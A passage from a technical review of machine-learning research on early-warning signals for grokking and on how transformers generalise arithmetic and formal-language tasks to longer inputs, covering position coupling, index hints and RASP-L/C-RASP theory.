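Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a network with random weights can pass such a test. Probes recovered the remainder of n modulo 16 perfectly from a trained base-8 encoder, an untrained one, and the raw input digits. The last two base-8 digits determine this remainder, so any network that preserves them will pass. The leading digit of the answer was a better test because it depends on several input digits. Probes recovered it with 61% accuracy from the raw digits, 85% from the untrained encoder and over 99% from the fully trained one. Without the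 raw-digit and untrained baselines, an accuracy of 85% from a trained encoder would look like good evidence of learning.

Measuring too early can also give misleading results. The effective rank of embeddings is roughly the number of independent directions they use, and some studies treat a low rank as a sign that the network has found a simple solution. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) measured this rank when held-out accuracy first reached 90% and again after much longer training. The first value was three to five times the final one in simple networks without attention, and 1.3 to 1.5 times the final one in transformers.

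The rank at the time of grokking does not always predict which networks will later simplify. Truong held the weight norm at different levels during training. At two neighbouring levels, the rank was 46 and 48 when the networks grokked. After long training, the first had fallen only to 42 and the second to 12.

Truong didn't test any early-warning signals, but the results matter for them because a fall in rank can't be used to predict grokking if it comes afterwards. In a transformer without layer normalisation, 87% of the fall was complete when the network grokked. Adding layer normalisation cut this to 25%. These figures come from only a few seeds, but they suggest that whether a fall in rank gives early warning of grokking could depend on the network's design.

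### Early-warning signals

A useful warning has to come before held-out accuracy rises and use a threshold chosen in advance. It also must not go off in runs that never generalise, because a warning that went off in every run would catch every case of grokking without distinguishing the runs that generalise from those that don't.

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposed a signal computed from the network's internal representations of held-out examples. It compares the distance between groups of examples with different answers to the spread within each group. Golwala chose the alarm threshold on one seed and kept it fixed for all the experiments. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came an average of 950 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95%, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. A fall in the weight norm came about 450 steps too late.

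The lead is consistent, but all eight runs grokked, so they can't show how often the signal would give a false alarm. Part of the lead may also be time when held-out accuracy was already climbing towards 95%. The signal also needs held-out examples with known answers. Anyone who has those can watch the held-out loss, so the signal is useful only if it moves before that loss does.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used the curvature of the loss as a warning signal. The method takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeats this in the opposite order, and measures how far apart the resulting weights are. If the gradient barely changes as the weights move, the order makes little difference. Xu tested the signal on SCAN, a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on tracking how deeply brackets are nested.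 The signal rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in at least 14 of 15 bracket runs.

Xu calculated the lead times after grokking had occurred and found that they closely followed a formula based on the grokking step. A close fit was almost guaranteed because the signal in the SCAN runs always appeared within the first 3,000 steps, while grokking came anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. When grokking came late, the lead was therefore nearly equal to the grokking step.

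The formula is also no help during training, because the grokking step is not yet known. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the signal appeared at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The alarm could also be triggered falsely, since it requires only a tenfold rise in curvature and a fixed minimum value. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature rose 30 to 50 times in runs that never grokked.

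Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, counted false alarms. They tracked the probabilities that a transformer gave to the right answers on 100 training examples and fitted a simple linear model to recent changes in these probabilities. They raised an alarm when the linear model fitted unusually badly twice in a row. They fixed this rule before testing it on 17 new runs of modular addition, five of which grokked.

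The rule caught four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in six of the 12 that didn't, so only four of its ten alarms were right. A more sensitive threshold caught all five but gave false alarms in 11 of the 12 other runs. With another group of seeds, the original rule gave almost no alarms and caught nothing. The signal is somewhat informative, since it generally ranked runs that grokked above those that didn't, but the alarm is too unreliable to use.

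*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) set a stricter standard, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of the runs that never generalised. No signal met this standard on the modular arithmetic runs. Some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than the successful ones did before their jump.

Results were better for networks trained on images of handwritten digits, where a combination of signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. But the combination failed when Howe changed the training method so that the weight norm no longer followed its usual course. Another signal appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it gave false alarms in a planned test on new runs, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting changes to the training method.

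Howe had much more success with induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that followed the current one last time. They depend on a previous-token head, which forms earlier and gives each position information about the token before it. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. The ability to copy appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the previous-token head passed a set threshold.

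Howe then predicted that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after this sign, and tested the prediction on new runs. It held in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a multiple of the time already elapsed. The new rule held in all five runs of a further test. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository before these runs, but no outside group has checked them.

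Even this signal can give false alarms. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, then trained ten networks in conditions that prevented them from learning to copy. The previous-token head still formed in all ten, giving a false alarm each time. Requiring an early sign of copying at the same time eliminated the false alarms.

The method works because researchers already knew which part forms first. For modular addition, Truong cites a possible equivalent by Sivasankar, which measures how well the parts of the Fourier circuit are synchronised. This measure reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. To be a useful warning, it would also have to stay low in networks that never grok.

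## How can transformers be made to handle longer numbers than they were trained on?

Some small transformers can add numbers of 100 or 200 digits after training on numbers of 20 or 30 digits. The methods used to achieve this mostly work by marking which digits belong in the same column. Networks that have to find the columns themselves usually can't add numbers as long, unless they also train on their own answers to longer sums.

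### Why longer sums are harder

Take 58,362 + 41,638 = 100,000. A transformer with one token per digit reads 5 8 3 6 2 + 4 1 6 3 8 = and then normally writes the answer from left to right. Longer sums cause three problems:

- **Alignment.** The two units digits, 2 and 8, are six tokens apart. In a sum of two 20-digit numbers they are 21 apart, so a network that has learned to add digits six tokens apart will add the wrong ones.
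- **Carries.** If the first number were 58,361, the answer would be 99,999. The network therefore has to work through all five columns, from right to left, before it can write the first digit of the answer.
- **Untrained positions.** With its answer, this sum takes up 18 tokens, whereas a 20-digit sum takes up as many as 63. If the network learns a separate vector for each position, training on five-digit sums never adjusts the vectors for positions 19 to 63.

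Lining up digits of the same place value seems to be the biggest problem. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained models on sums of up to 10 digits and tested them on 11-digit sums. They found that the models often added digits next to the correct ones. In tests on longer sums, errors were about as common without a carry as with one.

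Those models wrote the units first, which makes carries easier. In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) used networks that produce all the digits at once, and they attribute the gradual loss of accuracy on longer sums to long carry chains. In the example above, a carry from the units passes through four columns whose digits add up to 9. That happens in about one random five-digit sum in 22,000, but about one random 50-digit sum in 500 has a carry that travels at least as far, because there are many more places for it to start. Including more long carries among the short training sums improved accuracy on longer sums.

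### Reversed digits and other positions

The simplest remedy for carries is to write every number backwards. The example becomes 26385 + 83614 = 000001, and each new digit of the answer depends only on two input digits and the carry from the previous column. Nayoung Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that reversal made addition easier to learn and required fewer examples. Reversal doesn't solve the alignment problem, though. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, the 2023 method did not extend to any numbers longer than those in training.

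Zhou and colleagues noticed that training accuracy improved gradually with ordinary digits but jumped with reversed ones. They compare the jump to grokking, but a jump in training accuracy is not grokking.

Other remedies change the positional encoding, which represents where each token stands. Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers with absolute positions, trained on five-digit sums, failed at six digits, which they attribute to the network having to learn addition separately for each position. A relative encoding instead represents how far apart two tokens are. With relative positions and the same training sums, their best design scored 98.3% on 15-digit sums, but no design scored more than 21.3% at 20 digits. Model size had no consistent effect. With one kind of relative encoding, a six-layer transformer scored 97.2% at 15 digits, while a larger ten-layer one scored 47.3%.

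Sabbaghi and colleagues used relative positions to extend addition from five digits towards 50. Both teams padded short numbers to a fixed length with blank tokens. This helps a lot, because if every number takes up 20 tokens, matching digits can always be 21 tokens apart. But the network can also learn a false cue from the padding. Sabbaghi and colleagues' accuracy dropped abruptly at 50 digits, where the numbers filled the available space and left no blanks between them.

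Transformers with absolute encodings can fail on longer numbers even when every position has been trained. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained every position by adding zeros to the end of both numbers, so that 53 + 21 could become 5300 + 2100. The network got over 99.9% of these shifted sums right but still failed on ordinary ten-digit sums, mostly by getting the units digit wrong. In training, the units digit had always been zero whenever the far positions were in use.

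A sum longer than those in training contains new positions and new distances between matching digits. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separates the two with a copying task. The inputs always had 256 tokens, so no position was new, and the network had to copy ten tokens after a delay, which was 15 to 25 tokens in training. All the networks did well at those delays, but accuracy fell at others, so new distances can cause failure even when no positions are new. Training on a wider range of delays helped, although the benefit grew more slowly than the range.

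In that experiment, networks with no positional encoding did best outside the training range. They can still infer some order because each token can draw information only from earlier ones. Rotary encoding, a relative method that most large open language models use, did worst. Kazemnejad and colleagues had also found in 2023 that leaving out positional encoding worked well on small algorithmic tasks.

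For addition, Zhou and colleagues got better results with FIRE, a relative encoding that measures the distance between tokens as a share of the sequence so far, which keeps distances in long inputs within the range seen in training. They combined it with a method by Ruoss and colleagues (2023) that numbers the tokens in increasing order but with random gaps, so five tokens might be numbered 3, 17, 40, 41 and 90. Short training examples can then include the high position numbers that long inputs need. Random numbering improved FIRE but made another relative encoding much worse, so no single encoding is best for every set-up.

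### Labelling the columns

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues introduced index hints, which are letters that label the columns of a sum, so 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. The network can then match digits by their letters instead of counting tokens. During training, the letters for each sum start at a random point in a long list, so that the short sums together cover the whole list.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined index hints with reversed digits, the FIRE positional encoding and random numbering. They trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits, and its best run scored over 98% on 100-digit sums. Without the hints, every positional encoding they tried failed on longer sums.

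That success depended heavily on chance. Ten networks were trained on the same examples in the same order, with different random starting weights. All ten reached nearly zero training loss and were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums ranged from almost perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. In another test, with three sets of starting weights and five data orders, changing only the order of the examples could also make a large difference, although some starting weights did well with most orders. Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during training. We therefore can't tell from the training loss or a test at familiar lengths which network will handle longer sums.

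Regularisation may matter too. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) found that weight decay, a form of regularisation that helps small networks grok, can make it harder for language models to handle texts longer than those in training.

Position coupling puts the column labels into the positional encoding instead of the text. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, illustrate it with 653 + 49 = 702:

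1. Add zeros so that the input numbers have the same length and the answer has one digit more, giving 653 + 049 = 0702.
2. Reverse the answer, so that the network writes 2070.
3. Pick a random starting number, here 6, and number the digits of each input from left to right.
4. Give each digit of the answer the same number as the input digits in its column. The extra digit at the front of the answer gets the next number down.
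5. Turn each number into a learned vector and add it to the token's own vector.

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position number** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

All three units digits (3, 9 and 2) have position number 8, and they would share a position number in a sum of any length. Starting the numbering at a random point during training ensures that short sums train the higher position numbers too. At test time the starting point is fixed.

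The network can also work out each carry from a single column. To write the 7, it adds 6, 0 and any carry from the tens column. The input digits in the tens column, 5 and 4, add up to 9, but the answer has a 0 there, so the total must have been 10 and there is a carry. Cho and colleagues examined a trained one-layer network and found that one part of its attention picked out the two digits to add and another picked out the three digits that determine the carry.

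A one-layer transformer with suitable weights can provably add extremely long numbers in this way. With vectors of 64 numbers per token, the formula in the proof allows more than eight million digits. Trained networks did not learn the exact rule, since the length they could handle depended on the length they were trained on. Those trained on up to 10 digits stayed above 95% accuracy up to 70 digits, and those trained on up to 20 digits did so up to 135.

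McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method, called Abacus embeddings, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. They write all numbers backwards and count the digits from the start of each number. During training, the count starts at a random point between 1 and 100. With 20-digit training numbers, the count therefore reaches about 120, which is also the greatest length at which they report success.

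The table compares the main results for adding two numbers:

| Method | Longest training numbers | Test numbers | Exact-match accuracy | How the team chose the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions (Jelassi and colleagues) | 5 digits | 15 digits | 98.3% | Mean of 3 seeds, best design |
| Index hints and FIRE (Zhou and colleagues) | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% | Best of 10 runs |
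| Abacus embeddings and looped layers (McLeish and colleagues) | 20 digits | Up to 100 digits | 99.1% | Mean of 3 runs |
| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95% | Median of 8 runs |

The Abacus and position coupling results are more convincing than the index-hint result because they describe typical runs instead of the best one. When Cho and colleagues wrote their own version of index hints and trained it on up to 30 digits, it handled at most 50 digits and failed completely from 70 digits up. But they also chose the best version of each network by its loss on 200-digit sums. Although they didn't train the networks on those sums, making this choice required long examples.

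These methods work because the experimenter already knows how the columns line up. Their success shows that a transformer can learn digit sums and carries from short examples when given this alignment, but not that it could have discovered the alignment itself.

In a sorting test by McLeish and colleagues, Abacus embeddings, which label each digit's place, helped networks handle longer numbers but not longer lists. The networks were trained on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. On numbers of up to 30 digits, Abacus scored 68.6% and FIRE scored 55.3%. On lists of up to 30 numbers, Abacus scored only 9.7% and FIRE scored 21.4%.

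### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer uses the same layers several times, much as a person adding by hand repeats one procedure for every column. McLeish and colleagues found that, even without Abacus embeddings, looped networks trained on numbers of up to 40 digits did better on longer sums than ordinary networks with about ten times as many parameters. With Abacus embeddings, looping the layers and feeding in the original input again at each layer raised accuracy on longer sums from 92.9% to 99.1%.

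The number of repetitions can also grow with the length of the problem, as in a method by Fan and colleagues. *Position as Probability* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that Fan and colleagues' networks add perfectly after the prescribed number of repetitions, but that accuracy falls to zero with fewer or more. Someone therefore has to supply the right number, or the network has to learn when to stop, which is the aim of *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*.

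### Learning from its own answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, avoided column labels altogether. They used an ordinary transformer with 14 million parameters and no positional encoding. For addition with reversed digits, the procedure was:

1. Train the network on two million correctly answered sums of up to 16 digits.
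2. Have it answer 50,000 new sums of 17 digits.
3. Add these sums to the training data, with the network's own answers in place of correct ones.
4. Train for another 1,500 steps, drawing half of the examples from the newest set.
5. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

The network was still almost perfect at 100 digits, after more than 80 rounds. Its answers had to be very accurate in every round. If accuracy had fallen by just 1% of its previous value each round, the network would have been right less than half the time by the end.

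With digits in the usual order, errors built up and the method failed within a few rounds. Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers were often too short, so they discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, a network first trained on sums of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. The filter doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it relies on the experimenter knowing that longer sums should have longer answers.

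For multiplication, they also trained five networks with different seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, individual networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the kept answers were right. This works because networks with different seeds tend to make different mistakes, the same variation that makes single runs unreliable.

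By the end, the network has trained on long sums, so its success at 100 digits is not strictly length generalisation. In each round it only has to handle one more digit than before. Still, nobody gives it the correct answers to the longer sums, so an ordinary transformer must have learned something that works slightly beyond its training range.

Training on long examples of a related task can also help. In *Extrapolation by Association*, the related tasks included adding each column without carries and marking where carries occur. Networks trained on long examples of these tasks could do reversed addition on longer numbers than their training sums contained. The related tasks train the network to line up digits over long distances, which it would otherwise have to learn from short sums alone.

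### Longer lists and products

Adding many numbers at once is harder because the network has to combine more digits for each digit of the answer. Later in 2024, Cho and colleagues had the network write out the running total, so that it only has to add two numbers at each step. For 57 + 48 + 96, the running totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201, and the network writes each one with its digits reversed. Every token also gets a second position number that matches each input number to its step.

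The models were trained on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, and tested on lists of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. Two-layer networks scored at least 90% at every size, while the larger six-layer networks fell as low as 67.8%. The biggest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy on them means about one error per 10,000 tokens. The method needed both position coupling and written steps. Position coupling without written steps scored almost zero beyond the training range, and written steps with either no positional encoding or FIRE failed on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

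The same combination helped with parity, where Anil and colleagues' models had failed on longer strings even with written steps. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, written steps alone worked for strings of up to 35 bits, and adding position coupling extended this to 100 bits.

Multiplication is even harder, because every digit of one number must be multiplied by every digit of the other. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks on products of five-digit and three-digit numbers, and relative positions weren't enough to make them work on longer numbers. But replacing just 50 of the 5,000 training examples with products of 35-digit and three-digit numbers allowed the networks to multiply other numbers of that size. This isn't strictly length generalisation either, because the training data included long numbers. It suggests the networks needed little extra information, though, since training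 on short products first and then on long ones took many more long examples.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained networks only on products of three-digit and five-digit numbers, and the networks could then multiply three-digit by 20-digit numbers. The researchers gave all the digits of a number the same position label, because each digit has to be multiplied by every digit of the other number. Position coupling extended multiplication by a two-digit number from 40-digit numbers to numbers with at least 100 digits. In all these experiments, only one of the two numbers got longer.

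To lengthen both factors in a multiplication, Cho and colleagues had the network write out the steps of long multiplication. For 37 × 925, it writes 37 × 5 = 185, 37 × 2 = 74 and 37 × 9 = 333, then adds them with the right shifts to get 34,225. Each token has three position numbers to keep track of the digits, the steps and the shifts. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, the networks scored at least 78.55% when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15. Without the written steps, they couldn't handle the lengths they were trained on. Lee and colleagues also used written steps, and trained on filtered answers to go from multiplying five-digit numbers to multiplying nine-digit numbers with almost perfect accuracy.

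A different kind of network can handle much longer numbers. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) arranged the products of individual bits in a grid and trained a cellular automaton, a network that repeatedly updates each cell from the cells around it. It had only 321 parameters and trained on numbers of two to six bits, but it correctly computed all 50 random multiplications that Wei tested at 4,096 bits.

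Wei gave this network a lot of help by using a grid that already put each digit product in a useful place and training data that contained the correct result of every update. The result is therefore stronger evidence that long multiplication consists of simple local steps than that a network can discover those steps. Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPUs had reached 2,000 bits after learning from problems and final answers alone.

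Wei also trained small transformers on the same grid in the same way. They learned to make each update correctly at the training sizes, but scored 0% on larger products, where they had to repeat the updates on a larger grid. Wei attributes this to the transformer's attention weights, which always add up to 1 and so spread differently when there are more cells. Failing to learn the individual steps therefore can't explain most of these transformers' problems with longer inputs.

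## Can we predict which tasks transformers will extend to longer inputs?

Researchers can often predict this, because transformers usually extend a task to longer inputs only if one short program, made of operations that suit a transformer, solves it at every length, and they usually succeed when such a program exists. It is harder to predict how long the training inputs must be or how many a network needs.

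### Programs that suit a transformer

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed this idea in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, which also introduced index hints. They started from RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer layer can do. A RASP program can apply the same operation to every token, or combine values from earlier positions, as attention does. It can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

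Transformers would struggle to learn some RASP programs, so Zhou and colleagues defined a stricter version called RASP-L. Its most important restriction concerns positions. A program can check whether one token comes before another, or move to the next or previous token, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

They conjectured that a transformer trained until it is almost perfect at the training lengths will probably extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

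- A single transformer could produce the correct next token at every input length.
- A short RASP-L program could do the same.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that is right on them but wrong on longer inputs.

This is a prediction about behaviour. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained network contains the program.

Counting from one number to another meets these conditions. Given "2 5 >", the network should write 2 3 4 5. A program can look at the last token, write the first number if that token is ">", stop if it equals the second number, and otherwise add one. These steps are the same for sequences of any length. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks didn't generalise to longer ones at all, which fits the condition about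 varied data.

How hard a string is to copy depends on whether its tokens repeat. If they are all different, the network can look in the original string for the token it has just written and write the one that follows. Networks trained on strings of up to 40 such tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string contains only a's and b's, the token just written appears in many places, so the network has to keep track of its position. Networks trained on these strings failed on longer ones.

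Plain addition also requires the network to do arithmetic on positions to find which digits to add together, and the carries come from digits it hasn't written yet. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance for inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

Index hints and reversed digits make the addition program much shorter. The hints remove the position arithmetic, and reversing the digits makes each carry available when it is needed. Addition in the usual digit order can also be programmed with hints alone, but the program is much longer.

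Zhou and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by using sums with the longest possible carry chains, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. All the networks had index hints. With reversed digits, most runs were perfect on 50-digit sums once the training sums went beyond 40 digits. With the usual order, the networks failed at these sums in every run, although they could extend random sums, which mostly have short carry chains. After training on an even mix of carry lengths, networks could extend addition in the usual order too. This success is good evidence for the conjecture, because the change to the training data was based on it.

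The conjecture also implies that writing out steps can make a task harder. A short program can find the most frequent letter in a list, and networks trained on this task with lists of up to 10 letters had a median accuracy of 50% on lists of 60. When the networks had to write intermediate steps that seem natural to people but need a longer program, they learned more slowly and did worse on longer lists.

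In these experiments, a task counted as hard if the researchers couldn't write a short program for it, but someone else might find one. Finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is also probably impractical, so experimenters can't use the conjecture to work out in advance how varied the data must be.

### Hundreds of generated tasks

Cheng (2025) tested the conjecture on many more tasks in *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington. Cheng used software to combine RASP-L operations into 1,382 tasks, keeping only the shortest program for each, and trained transformers on 137 of them. The inputs were strings of zeros and ones, and each output was as long as its input. The transformers scored almost perfectly at the training lengths but close to zero at other lengths. Cheng concluded that the conjecture doesn't hold beyond a few handcrafted tasks.

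Some of the networks knew the right answer but not when to stop. Cheng showed this with the task of finding the most frequent symbol:

| Required output | Accuracy at lengths 41–50 | Accuracy at lengths 91–100 |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol, once | 98% | 92% |
| The symbol, repeated to the length of the input | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with the correct output length supplied | 93% | 90% |

By Cheng's count, failure to stop accounts for 13% of cases.

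Many of the other failures may not contradict the conjecture either. The conjecture concerns programs that choose the next token, whereas Cheng's programs turn a whole input into a whole output. A network that writes such an output one token at a time may have to find the 37th input digit to write the 37th output digit. The same problem makes it hard to copy strings with repeated tokens, where the conjecture predicts failure. Copying was one of Cheng's tasks. Cheng acknowledges that Zhou and colleagues wrote next-token programs by hand, and that the software couldn't produce such programs for every task.

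Position lookup may not be the whole explanation, because inserting unique marker words into the strings didn't help. The training data may also have been too uniform. One chapter gives the training lengths as 21 to 30, while another treats lengths up to 20 as familiar. A better test would generate next-token programs directly and train on a wider range of lengths.

### Counting programs

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* with C-RASP, a formal language of counting programs. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". An extended version can also use nearby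 positions and regular patterns such as every second position.

Majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, needs only one comparison of two counts. For the string abaab, the counts are:

| Letter | a | b | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a's so far** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **b's so far** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **More a's than b's?** | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

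The same comparison works for a string of any length. A transformer can make this comparison by attending equally to every token, which gives the share of a's (here 3/5), and then checking whether that share is more than half.

Parity has no C-RASP program. Comparing the number of a's with a fixed number gives an answer that changes only once as the a's increase. For example, "at least three a's" is false for zero, one or two and true from then on. But parity changes with every a. A program could handle up to 20 a's with 20 comparisons, but any fixed list of comparisons fails once there are enough a's. The full proof also has to rule out programs that count the results of other counts. Anil and colleagues' parity network behaved as if it had a fixed list of comparisons, because it seemed to have learned the answer separately for each number of ones.

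Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner eventually generalises to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. For each length n, the learner is given the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. It then chooses a transformer that fits all of them and is nearly as simple as possible. Complexity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and attention between distant tokens that depends only on their positions.

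If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformers stay below some fixed level of complexity, however large n becomes. Only a finite number of algorithms are that simple. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so the learner can rule it out once the training inputs are long enough. Once all the wrong ones are ruled out, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n tokens.

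The same framework excludes plain addition and copying arbitrary strings. If one person has the first half of the input and another has the second half, then for any task the framework covers, the first person can send a short message containing everything the second needs to finish the computation. Doubling the input adds only a fixed number of bits to this message. But checking whether the two halves are identical requires information about every token in the first half, so the message would have to double in length when the input does.

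Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens and the test inputs up to 150. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs on all 13 languages that have a C-RASP program, but failed on the four that don't.

One of those four is the language of strings of a's, b's and e's whose last letter other than e is b. A person can easily check this by ignoring the e's, but a counting program has trouble finding the most recent a or b when it can be any distance away.

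The match between theory and experiment is impressive, but Huang and colleagues searched for training settings that worked on inputs of up to about 100 tokens. Only the results from 101 to 150 tokens test lengths that they didn't use in this search. These results show that suitable settings exist, but most settings may not work.

Transformers can also represent many tasks that have no C-RASP program. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that solving such a task requires a larger model or larger weights as inputs get longer. Training that favours simple solutions is therefore likely to find one that works only at the training lengths.

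### A test for regular languages

Until recently, researchers had to classify each regular language separately, by writing a C-RASP program for it or proving that none exists. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) gives a procedure that decides, for any regular language, whether such a program exists.

Two similar languages illustrate the problem. Strings in one consist of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in the other consist of ab and aabb in any order. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on strings of up to 150 performed very differently on the two languages.

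A counting program can recognise the language with bbaa by tracking the number of a's minus the number of b's. This difference is zero between blocks and falls below zero only during bbaa, when it goes to −1, then −2, and back. The program can count the drops from 0 to −1 and the drops from −1 to −2. These two totals must be equal every time the difference returns to zero, and the first faulty block makes them unequal.

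This check fails for the language with aabb, because both of its blocks raise the difference to 1 but only aabb raises it to 2. In the invalid string ab aababb, the difference rises from 0 to 1 twice and from 1 to 2 twice, as it does in the valid string aabb aabb. Since the totals are the same, the program would also need to track the order of recent letters.

Yang and colleagues tested a wide range of regular languages and report that C-RASP was better than older classifications at predicting which ones transformers would extend to longer inputs.

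### How much training is enough?

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees length generalisation once the training inputs are long enough, but doesn't give the required length. Izzo, Nichani and Lee calculated the first bounds on that length for modified transformers with one or two layers in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*.

In March 2026, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate the required length for every size of C-RASP program, even if the programs have only two levels of counting. For example, if we know the correct program has at most 100 symbols, the required length is a length N such that seeing all strings of up to N letters is enough to identify what the program computes.

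The proof uses equations in whole numbers. The number of times each letter occurs in a string can stand for the value of a variable, so a program can check x + y = z by comparing counts. With a second level of counting, it can also check x × y = z. For any set of such equations, there is a program that accepts only strings containing a solution. If the equations have no solution, this program is equivalent to one that rejects every string. Anyone who could calculate N could find out whether the equations have a solution by testing all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have already proved that no algorithm can determine this for all equations.

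The result concerns the worst case among all programs of a given size, so a particular task may not need extremely long training inputs. For majority, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier result by Chen and colleagues that programs with one level of counting need strings no longer than about the square of the largest number in the program.

Yang and colleagues calculated a bound on the required training length for a restricted class of programs, which can compare a sum of counts with a fixed number but can't subtract one count from another. These programs can do exactly what transformers with fixed numerical precision can do. The required length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need that much. For example, "at least 1,000 a's" and "at least 1,001 a's" are both short programs, since each number has only ten binary digits, but telling them apart requires a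 string with exactly 1,000 a's.

Another problem is that transformers fail to extend some tasks to longer inputs even though the tasks have a C-RASP program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) studies these tasks. Its main example is parity restricted to strings with at most k a's. This task has a C-RASP program for any fixed k, because a list of k comparisons is enough, but in experiments transformers fail to extend it when k is 50.

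They suggest that the number of training strings explains the failure. For the restricted programs and for those with one level of counting, they lowered the bound on this number from doubly exponential to exponential in program size. For a program of size 10, that is a drop from roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2¹⁰, ignoring constants. They did this by compressing repetition, so that a run of a thousand a's becomes "a, 1,000 times". Short compressed strings are enough to identify the program, and there are far fewer of them than long strings.

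Parity restricted to at most k a's needs a program that grows with k, so the new bound on the number of training strings is exponential in k. Checking whether there are more than k a's needs only one comparison, and its program grows with the number of digits in k, so its bound is much smaller and rises only as a power of k. In Zetzsche and colleagues' experiments, transformers extended tasks of this kind much better than restricted parity. The difference in program size is a plausible explanation, but an upper bound shows only that a certain number of strings is enough, not that restricted parity needs that many.

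### A few long strings or many short ones?

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) combines training length and number of examples in one bound for transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding. As such a network reads a string, its internal state can move forward through a series of stages but never back. If a trained network and the correct one agree on all strings up to some length C, they agree on every string.

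With random strings of two letters, each new letter has at least a 50% chance of moving to the next stage unless the final one has been reached. Let a(K) be the chance of at least C heads in K coin tosses. With N training strings of up to K letters, the error on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{\text{constant}}{N \times a(K)}$$

If C is 15, this gives the following requirements for the same guaranteed error. The number of strings is given relative to the number needed when the strings are very long.

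| Maximum length K | a(K) | Relative number of strings | Relative number of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00003 | 32,768 | 491,520 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 48 | 966 |
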